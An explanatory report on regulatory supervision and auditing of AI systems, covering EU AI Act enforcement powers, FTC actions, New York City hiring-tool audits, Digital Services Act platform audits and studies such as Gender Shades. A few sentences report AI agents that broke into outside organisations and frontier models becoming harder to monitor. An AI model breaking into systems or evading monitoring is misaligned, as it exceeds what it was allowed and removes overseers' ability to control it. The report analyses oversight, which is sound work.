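A national market surveillance authority would supervise the company that sells the ranking system, because that company built it on someone else's model. If the AI company sold a ranking system built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it instead. The amended Article 75, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, gives the AI Office sole competence when one provider or corporate group develops both the model and the system. The Office also has sole competence over AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Office would therefore supervise a candidate-ranking tool built into LinkedIn, which the Commission has designated as a very large platform.

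National authorities still supervise some systems built on a provider's own model, namely regulated products such as medical devices, critical infrastructure, systems for the courts, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. They also supervise most deployers. If the AI company's own ranking system produced biased scores, the AI Office would investigate the company, but a national authority would investigate an employer that let untrained staff use it. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces the legislators' reasons for centralising supervision, which are the reach of these systems and the Commission's existing role in supervising models.

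Article 74 of the EU AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives national authorities full access to a high-risk system's documentation and its training, validation and testing data. They can get the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. General EU product law also lets them inspect premises without notice and buy products under a cover identity. With an undercover purchase, they could check whether customers get the same model as inspectors.

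If a system breaks the rules, the authority can give the provider up to 15 working days to correct it, then restrict or withdraw it. But until the high-risk rules start in December 2027, authorities can enforce only the parts of the Act that already apply, such as its bans on certain practices.

An equality body investigating discrimination in hiring must now ask the market surveillance authority for documents held under the Act. The authority must obtain them from the company if necessary. Equality bodies can still ask companies directly where other laws allow it.

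Many member states have been slow to set up their authorities. The Future of Privacy Forum found that only five of the 27 had fully notified their contact points by the summer of 2026. Notification is also a poor guide to capacity. Ireland, one of the five, had divided the work among 15 bodies by September 2025, which could spread a small number of AI specialists thinly. Member states must report their authorities' staff and funding to the Commission every two years, but the Act does not require anyone to publish the figures.

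### An investigation by the AI Office

Suppose the high-risk rules already apply, the AI company sells its own ranking system, and applicants complain that it undervalues foreign qualifications. Under Articles 75a to 75d, the case could go like this:

1. **Complaint or suspicion.** The AI Office can act on a complaint or on its own initiative. A national authority with good reason to suspect a breach can ask it to step in, and must hear within four months whether it will.
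2. **Information request.** The company does not have to answer a "simple request", but risks a fine if it answers misleadingly. It must answer a request made by formal decision.
3. **Formal investigation.** The AI Office needs reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, and must notify the company. It can use its other powers before this point.
4. **Access and inspection.** The AI Office can order the company to open the system to examination, explain it and preserve records. Its officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy files, question staff and seal rooms.
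5. **Preliminary findings.** The AI Office tells the company what it thinks is wrong and which remedies it is considering. The company can see the case file, apart from confidential material, and reply.
6. **Commitments.** The company may offer at any stage of the proceedings to fix the problem, for example by retesting its scores for foreign qualifications every month. The AI Office can make the offer binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the company breaks its promise, the facts change or the company's information was misleading.
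7. **Decision.** If the AI Office finds a breach, it can order a remedy and impose a fine. It must publish the decision, and the company can challenge it at the Court of Justice.

The AI Office can also appoint independent experts and auditors to help it monitor compliance, whereas the Illinois law lets the developer choose the auditor. It can recover its costs from a company that has broken the rules. This arrangement resembles Gujarat's reformed system for pollution auditors, although the AI Office does not have to use outside auditors.

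Officials can inspect premises only within their jurisdiction. They may be able to enter a US developer's office in Dublin, but not the one in San Francisco, where its researchers and records may be. They can order remote access instead, but this gives the company more control over what they see. In some countries a judge must authorise a search. The judge can check that the search is not arbitrary or excessive, but cannot review whether the investigation is necessary.

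For most breaches, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. A company with 400 employees and a turnover of €100 million would face at most €3 million, while one with 900 employees and the same turnover could face €15 million.

A company that refuses to cooperate can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. A company that takes in €3.65 billion a year, or €10 million a day, could owe €500,000 for each day it blocks an inspection. After 219 days, it would have paid as much as the maximum 3% fine.

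### Powers over general-purpose models

The Commission has separate powers over the models themselves. *Article 91* lets it demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that is not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* lets it evaluate the model. It can ask for access to the model, including the source code, through a programming interface or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

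The European Union's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), a regulation in force since 10 August 2026, sets out how developers must give access, how the Commission selects experts and how it runs cases that may end in a fine. According to the law firm CMS, the draft allowed the Commission to require access to model weights and hosting infrastructure. With the weights, the Commission's experts could retrain a model as well as query it.

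The Commission can then ask the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (European Commission, *Article 93*). The article uses the word "request", but a developer that ignores the request can be fined, again up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office could search a company's EU offices while investigating its chatbot, but not while investigating the underlying model, because Articles 91 to 93 do not let officials enter a developer's premises. For the model, it would need to rely on requests for documents and access. This difference matters most for a powerful internal model that the company has not built into any product.

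A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt the Commission to act. Europe appointed 60 experts in June 2026, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" with its reasons. This gives outside scientists a formal way to raise a problem that the Commission's staff may have missed. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information the panel needs for its work. It cannot order anything itself, and the Commission does not have to evaluate the model after an alert.

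### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers over models took effect. More than 30 companies received requests, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing.

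The Commission's tone hardened after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. On 11 September its spokesman said that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In October the AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had broken into outside organisations. It had decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In November it asked for more information, including about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, Uuk writes.

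On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So about five months after the Hugging Face breach, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation of it.

### Subpoenas and settlements in the United States

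The FTC has no AI statute to enforce, so it relies mainly on a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It can use this ban against a company that lies about its safety tests. Unfairness is harder to prove, because the FTC must show that a practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

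In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. That month the European Commission was also asking both companies about security and monitoring, but under a law written for AI.

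An earlier case shows what the FTC can impose. From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to alert staff to suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid did not test the system's accuracy or track false matches. In less than a week, the system flagged the same person more than 900 times in over 130 stores across the country. Staff acting on false alerts followed, searched and accused innocent customers.

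The FTC's order of December 2023 barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years but imposed no fine. The company had to delete the photos it had collected and any algorithms developed from them. If it used another automated biometric system for security, it had to test the system beforehand and at least once a year afterwards, and shut it down if it could not control the risks. An outside assessor had to review Rite Aid's data security, but the company would test accuracy itself.

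The Rite Aid order is a useful model because it tied monitoring to a duty to stop using the system. It is unclear how well the monitoring would have worked, because Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, while it was still banned from using facial recognition.

State attorneys general can obtain similar promises under older laws that are not specific to AI. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million after the attorney general alleged that its automated lending model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest also agreed to test its models for unfair effects and report to the state. To obtain this settlement, the attorney general needed evidence of a pattern across applicants.

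Starting in 2028, Illinois's attorney general will receive only redacted audit reports on the largest AI developers. DLA Piper points out that the law gives no state body an explicit right to the full reports. The attorney general might obtain one through a subpoena or lawsuit, but may not know there is a reason to seek it if the developer has redacted the worst finding.

### Testing by agreement or ordering a correction

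The UK's AI Security Institute cannot demand access to a model, order a repair or fine a developer. This may help it in one respect, because a company can show it a dangerous flaw without giving evidence to the body that would punish it. The institute's staff can learn a great deal about frontier models, as their research on monitoring shows, but a company that expects a bad result can refuse a test or limit it.

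Chinese and South Korean authorities can order corrections, and China's internet regulator can also suspend a service. South Korea's science ministry has promised to use its powers sparingly for now. The fines it can impose are so small that an order to change a product would matter far more to a large developer.

### Do staff and speed matter more than legal powers?

Some regulators have strong powers but get results slowly. Five completed cases from different areas of law suggest that the speed of results depends as much on the kind of power a regulator has as on how quickly its officials work.

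| Case | Starting point | First restriction | Fine or final order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's privacy regulator and ChatGPT | Data leak, March 2023 | 10 days | €15 million fine after 21 months |
| California, NHTSA and Cruise | Pedestrian dragged, October 2023 | 22 days | $1.5 million federal penalty after 12 months |
| China's internet regulator and the taxi app DiDi | Security review, July 2021 | 2 days | 8 billion yuan fine after 12 months |
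| European Commission and X, under platform law | Formal case, December 2023 | None | €120 million fine after 24 months |
| FTC and Rite Aid | Company stopped using the system, July 2020 | None | Order with no fine after 41 months |

In these cases, authorities that could stop a service at once did so within weeks, while every fine took about a year or more. The cases are not a random sample, and the times are measured from different events. In Italy, OpenAI added privacy information and age checks to ChatGPT and restored it four weeks after the restriction. The fine came almost 20 months after that, and OpenAI challenged it. The temporary restriction probably did more to change the product than the fine did.

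When an authority restricts an AI system quickly, it acts before it has much evidence and may take a useful service away from millions of people. A power to suspend therefore works best when the authority has staff who can judge whether an alarming news report reflects a serious fault.

A regulator's headcount is a poor guide to whether it has people who can test a frontier model. The FTC had about 1,300 staff and a budget of roughly $425 million in 2024, but they cover competition and consumer protection across most of the economy. The European Commission set up its AI Office that year with plans for more than 140 staff, some of whom promote AI research and adoption instead of enforcing the law. The UK's AI Security Institute began with £100 million in 2023 and had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. It is much smaller than the FTC but probably has more people who can test a frontier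 model.

METR's review of Anthropic took about 28 working weeks of staff time, which gives a rough idea of how much work deep supervision would take. Repeating it for 30 developers would take about 825 working weeks, or a year's work for 18 people. An agency of 140 could manage that, but only if it could recruit people with METR's skills. Many developers would need a much lighter check. Computing costs could also be substantial, and a regulator would do better to pay them itself than to rely on free credits from the company it is reviewing, as METR did at OpenAI.

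EU legislators recognised the problem. In the recitals, they ask the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent, technically expert staff to act "within reasonable timeframes", although a recital does not bind the Commission to any number of staff. The amended Article 64 also requires adequate resources, subject to the normal budget process. In an open letter described by Uuk, campaigners and researchers warned that the most demanding duties still depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about the computing power a company used and its models' test scores.

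Expertise cannot replace legal power. METR had the skills to investigate OpenAI's agents but could not search the company's systems, and OpenAI decided what the public could read. An AI Office with equally skilled staff could order a company to preserve records and could publish its decision without the company's approval. The claim that powers matter less than resources therefore fits the EU, which already has broad powers and now needs people to use them. It fits the UK poorly, because the institute there has the staff but no power to compel developers.

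Even in the EU, the Act's scope and the length of proceedings may be bigger obstacles than staffing in the first big case. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter think the incidents, which happened during testing, could count as risk-assessment failures despite the Act's research exemption, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act reaches that far. If the Commission opens a case in January 2027 and takes as long as it did with X, it will decide in early 2029. By then the companies will probably have replaced the models involved several times.

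## Have required audits found problems or changed conduct?

Required audits have found faults in hiring tools and online platforms, but there is little evidence that companies corrected them as a result. In New York City, few employers have published an audit. In the EU, most of the largest platforms have received a negative opinion in each round of audits, and one replaced its auditor after a critical report. The clearest corrections followed an audit that no law required, which named three companies whose software often misclassified the faces of darker-skinned women.

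### How New York City measures bias

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

The main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. US agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

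If a tool gives scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This measure suits the ranking system badly because it can miss disparities among the top-ranked applicants. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The ratio of the two shares is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if recruiters read only the top 20 applications, and 18 of those are from men, a woman's application is one-ninth as likely to be read as a man's.

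The law also lets an auditor pool data from several jobs and employers that use the same tool, which can hide a problem in one of them. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for each of two jobs. For the first job, the tool selects 50 people from group A and 30 from group B, a ratio of 0.6. For the second, it selects 50 from group A and 55 from group B. The pooled selection rates are 50% for group A and 42.5% for group B, a ratio of 0.85.

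At pymetrics, the hiring-software vendor, overall results obscured adverse impact in individual jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* found that across about four million applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When the researchers examined each job separately, about 11% of the jobs with enough data showed adverse impact on Black applicants, even after a correction for the number of tests. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to such jobs.

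### Why a missing audit may not be a breach

In late 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

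The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides whether its own hiring meets one of these conditions. Two employers could use the same ranking system, and only the one whose recruiters treat the score as the most important factor would need an audit.

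An employer may also appear to have no audit because it uses no such tool, does not know about the law, is waiting for an auditor, or posted the report where nobody can find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether the missing audit breaks the law. Some later writers have overlooked this. For example, *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) describes all 391 as "covered employers", but the study did not establish that the law covered them all.

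The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs, so that it would comply with the law. That is a change in conduct, but nobody knows whether its recruiters choose more fairly than the tools do.

Employers have a financial reason not to publish a bad result. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. Wright and colleagues cite interviews in which auditors said some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer removed a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began, but the researchers could not establish why.

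### What the published audits found

The 2023 study found that only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. But a larger study, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), covered 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them.

The two findings are more compatible than they look, because one audit can report dozens of ratios for different combinations of race and sex. In the earlier study, 2.3% of ratios fell below 0.8. At that rate, about half of all audits with 30 ratios would contain at least one ratio below 0.8, assuming the ratios were independent. Some low ratios also reflect chance. If a tool selects eight of 20 people from one group and six of 20 from another, a difference of only two people produces a ratio of 0.75.

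Missing data can make a reported impact ratio misleading. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool selected 30 of 100 known women and 40% of men, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.75, and 50 more applicants did not give their sex. If all 50 were women, women's true selection rate could be anywhere from 20% (30 of 150), if the tool rejected all 50, to 53% (80 of 150), if it selected them all. Women's impact ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.33.

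Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This is unlikely, since it assumes every unknown applicant belonged to one group. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the figure would be 28%.

Some audits did not test the tool's real effects. The law allows invented "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports used it. In some cases the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores favour no group on average, so a good result from them is not evidence that the tool is fair.

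The audits cannot show whether tools have become fairer either. The researchers found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the later reports appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier ones, and many did not identify the version of the tool. A ratio could improve because the vendor fixed the tool, the applicants changed, or the auditor pooled data from a different set of employers.

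### How closely did the city check?

The city's consumer and worker protection department enforces the law, mainly in response to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called that enforcement "ineffective" in a review covering July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the review.

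The department found one problem in the audits that 32 companies had posted. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Complaints also often failed to reach the department. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline about hiring tools, operators sent 75% of the calls to the wrong place.

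Few applicants can tell that they have grounds to complain, and most complaints made by phone may be misrouted. The department agreed to carry out most of the recommendations, including better routing of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. Demonstrations would help the department determine whether the law covers a tool, which it cannot do from posted documents.

### The EU's audits of large platforms

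The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) avoids New York's counting problem because the European Commission designates the very large platforms and search engines that need an audit. Each must pay an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the law, including the rules on illegal content, advertising and the recommender systems that choose what users see. The company publishes the report and its response to the auditor's recommendations, so outsiders can tell if a report is missing. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) names Temu and XNXX as the two services that had not published one by December 2025.

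The first round of DSA audits covered 19 services. Three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the audits (Albert 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). Every report except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions (Compact 2026), yet companies met more than 85% of the requirements on average (Tech Policy Press, *5 things to know about the digital services acts first risk assessments*). Both findings can hold because one failed obligation is enough to make the overall opinion negative.

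KPMG, which is itself a DSA auditor, compared the first two rounds:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Audits published | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Individual obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

In 2025 only the video site Stripchat received a fully positive overall opinion, and Snapchat's was positive with comments. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion. Platforms most often failed the DSA's requirement to promptly tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how they can challenge the decision. 43% of the audits gave a negative opinion on this requirement.

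The fall from 11% to 6% suggests that companies corrected some faults. For instance, auditors gave no negative opinions on recommender systems in the second round. But the percentages leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion, so the number of negative opinions can fall even if the company corrected nothing. Four services were also new in 2025. The method of counting can also exaggerate a change. Wikipedia went from no negative opinions to the highest share of negative opinions of any service, but its auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG counted that opinion once for every obligation in the article.

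### X changes its auditor

The DSA requires large platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or to children. Albert read all 19 first-round audit reports and found that auditors mostly checked whether a company had documented a process for doing so. Their recommendations were also often about procedure. Three auditors advised a client to clarify when a new feature calls for a fresh risk assessment, without judging whether the client had already launched a feature that needed one.

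X's auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one to give negative opinions on these duties. It found that X had not properly analysed how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X declined to carry out FTI's related recommendations, arguing that the law was unclear and that the Commission, which was already investigating, might reach a different view.

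For the second round, X hired another firm, BDO, which reached no conclusion on the obligations under investigation. BDO was following guidance from an industry group that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. In the first round, the same approach had left AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok without an opinion on their management of systemic risk. According to KPMG, the opinions BDO did give X in 2025 were all positive, some with comments.

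Reasonable arguments support both decisions. The Commission may have evidence that the auditor has not seen, and an auditor whose opinion conflicts with the Commission's could face legal trouble. The DSA does not require a company to keep its auditor, and some other EU rules make companies change auditors to protect independence. But as a result, auditors say less about the most important suspected breaches than about other matters. A company under investigation can also choose a firm that it expects to stay silent, which the factories in the Gujarat experiment could not do once a lottery assigned their auditors.

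The Commission has other ways to obtain a correction. KPMG reports that by January 2026 it had sent 58 requests for information under the DSA and opened 15 investigations. Three investigations had ended, two with binding commitments and one with a fine. These outcomes came from the Commission's own inquiries, and it is unclear how much the audits contributed.

### Checking documents or checking behaviour

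Researchers have also criticised how DSA auditors gather evidence. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how the first-round audits of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok handled the rules on recommender systems, advertising that uses sensitive data, and advertising to children. It found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. EY audited the first three platforms and KPMG audited TikTok, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025).

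The auditors followed a general assurance standard that grew out of financial auditing. Under this standard, auditors read policies, interview managers, inspect samples of code or settings, and sometimes repeat a procedure themselves. These methods work well when a control that works today will probably work tomorrow. A recommender system, however, responds to each user's behaviour, so its documentation may not show what it does.

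Solarova and colleagues cite a study of TikTok's explanations of why it recommends a video. The app gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos it showed to test accounts, although those accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who only confirmed that TikTok provides explanations would have missed this problem.

They propose simulating users and recording how the system responds, which would test what users experience. For example, an auditor could create accounts that pose as children and check whether the adverts they receive match the interests they display. The results would depend on choices such as how long each account browses, and the researchers accept that rigid common methods might not suit every platform.

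On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), so required audits will soon cover a chatbot. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million users in the EU and has until the end of December to comply (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). Other services have already published their third round of reports. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a searchable library of these documents, which should make it easier to check whether a fault in one year's audit returns in the next.

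### Auditing the government's own algorithms

National audit offices have an advantage over private auditors because the bodies they examine neither choose nor pay them. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit tested nine algorithms used by Dutch public bodies. Its criteria covered governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT controls and ethics. Three met all the basic requirements and six did not. The police, for example, had not checked for bias in a system that predicted where and when crime was likely. The national office for identity data relied on a supplier's algorithm to assess passport photos and could not itself verify the algorithm's quality.

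The Court followed this with a broader survey in 2024. Seventy public bodies reported 433 AI systems, of which only about 5% appeared in the government's public register. The bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems already in use. The weaknesses therefore extended well beyond the nine algorithms. But the survey relied on what the bodies reported and did not retest the six algorithms that had fallen short, so it cannot show whether anyone corrected them.

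New York City has a similar gap in its knowledge of its own AI systems. A state audit in August 2026 noted that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. The increase could mean agencies are using more AI, reporting it more fully, or both.

### Five years of records in Barcelona

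One of the most detailed audits of a hiring process examined Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, which matches job seekers with employers. Its staff search a commercial platform called TalentClue, review the profiles it returns and send a shortlist to the employer. Galdón-Clavell, whose firm Eticas audits algorithms, analysed about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from September 2017 to September 2022. The audit was part of an EU research project and was not legally required.

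A simple check would have found nothing wrong. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The disparities appeared when the audit examined the shortlists for different kinds of job:

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Pay of €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
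| Pay above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women aged 46 to 55 had a ratio of 0.77 compared with men of the same age. In 15 of 20 sectors, the platform and staff matched women with lower-paid vacancies than men. People over 55 did not appear in the data, although they made up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The agency may have failed to reach them or filtered them out, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data.

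The audit could not establish what caused the disparities. TalentClue's maker did not disclose how the platform matches and ranks candidates, even to the agency. The agency's staff could filter by sex and age, but nobody recorded which filters or keywords they used, whom the platform left out, or why staff rejected a profile. Employers did not report what happened after they received a shortlist. Sex was missing from 24% of the records, and the data contained nothing about skills or experience. The gap between men and women could therefore come partly from differences in qualifications and partly from the software, the staff or the employers' requirements.

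A test of TalentClue alone would have missed anything the staff did, and an audit in a single year could have overstated or understated the disparity. The gap in shortlisting rates between men and women fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Overall rates also halved, from about 18% to 9%, which by itself would have cut the gap to about 3.3 points. The disparity therefore seems to have shrunk in relative terms too, but nobody recorded a deliberate correction that would explain it. Galdón-Clavell recommends continuous monitoring, better records and a right to information from the vendor. The paper does not report whether the agency adopted any of these measures.

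### When publicity worked

The best-known evidence that an AI audit can lead to corrections comes from a 2018 audit that no law required. *Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's sex from a photo. The photos were of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The software made almost no mistakes with lighter-skinned men but misclassified between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women. The published results named the companies.

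Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in 2019 in *Actionable Auditing*. All three companies had released new versions. The researchers also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not named.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Errors, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
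| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three named companies improved a great deal, and Amazon and Kairos did worse than all three. This fits the idea that publicity led to the corrections, especially since the named companies had performed only a year or so earlier about as badly as Amazon and Kairos did in the second test. It does not prove it, because the researchers did not choose the companies at random, and there are no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos to show whether they were also improving. The second test also used the same photos as the first, so a company could have done well partly by preparing for that test.

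The conditions were also unusually favourable, because anyone could buy access to the software and repeat the test, each photo had a label to check the answer against, and customers could switch to a competitor. None of this is true of the ranking system, and applicants cannot avoid it.

### What nobody has measured

An audit can take place without finding a fault, and an auditor can find a fault that nobody corrects. The evidence becomes thinner at each stage:

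| Case | Did the audit take place? | Did it find a fault? | Did anyone correct the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | 18 of 391 employers had posted one; the number required to is unknown | 53% of 116 published audits had a ratio below 0.8 | Unknown |
| Digital Services Act | Yes, for 19 services and then 23; two others published none | Yes, at most services | Some probably did; X rejected its auditor's advice on systemic risks |
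| Netherlands Court of Audit | Yes, of nine algorithms | Yes, in six | The 2024 survey did not retest them |
| Barcelona Activa | Yes, as research | Yes, but not the cause | Not reported |
| *Gender Shades* | Yes, without a legal duty | Yes, at all three companies | Yes, to differing degrees |

No published study has measured whether a legal duty to audit AI makes decisions fairer or safer than they would otherwise have been. Published audits are not enough to determine this, because they leave out employers that have no audit or keep theirs private. Even a clear improvement after an audit may have another cause. Epic's second sepsis model performed much better than the first, which outside researchers had criticised, but that does not establish how much the criticism contributed to the improvement.

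A government could test whether required audits change conduct by phasing in a new duty at random, much as the Gujarat researchers did with their reforms. Suppose a law covers 400 employers that use hiring software. The government could choose 200 by lottery to have an audit in the first year and require the rest to have one in the second. At the end of the first year, testers would send the same invented applications to all 400 and compare how often equally qualified applicants from different groups reached the shortlist. Employers that had stopped using the software would have to stay in the comparison, because their recruiters might be more biased than the software was.
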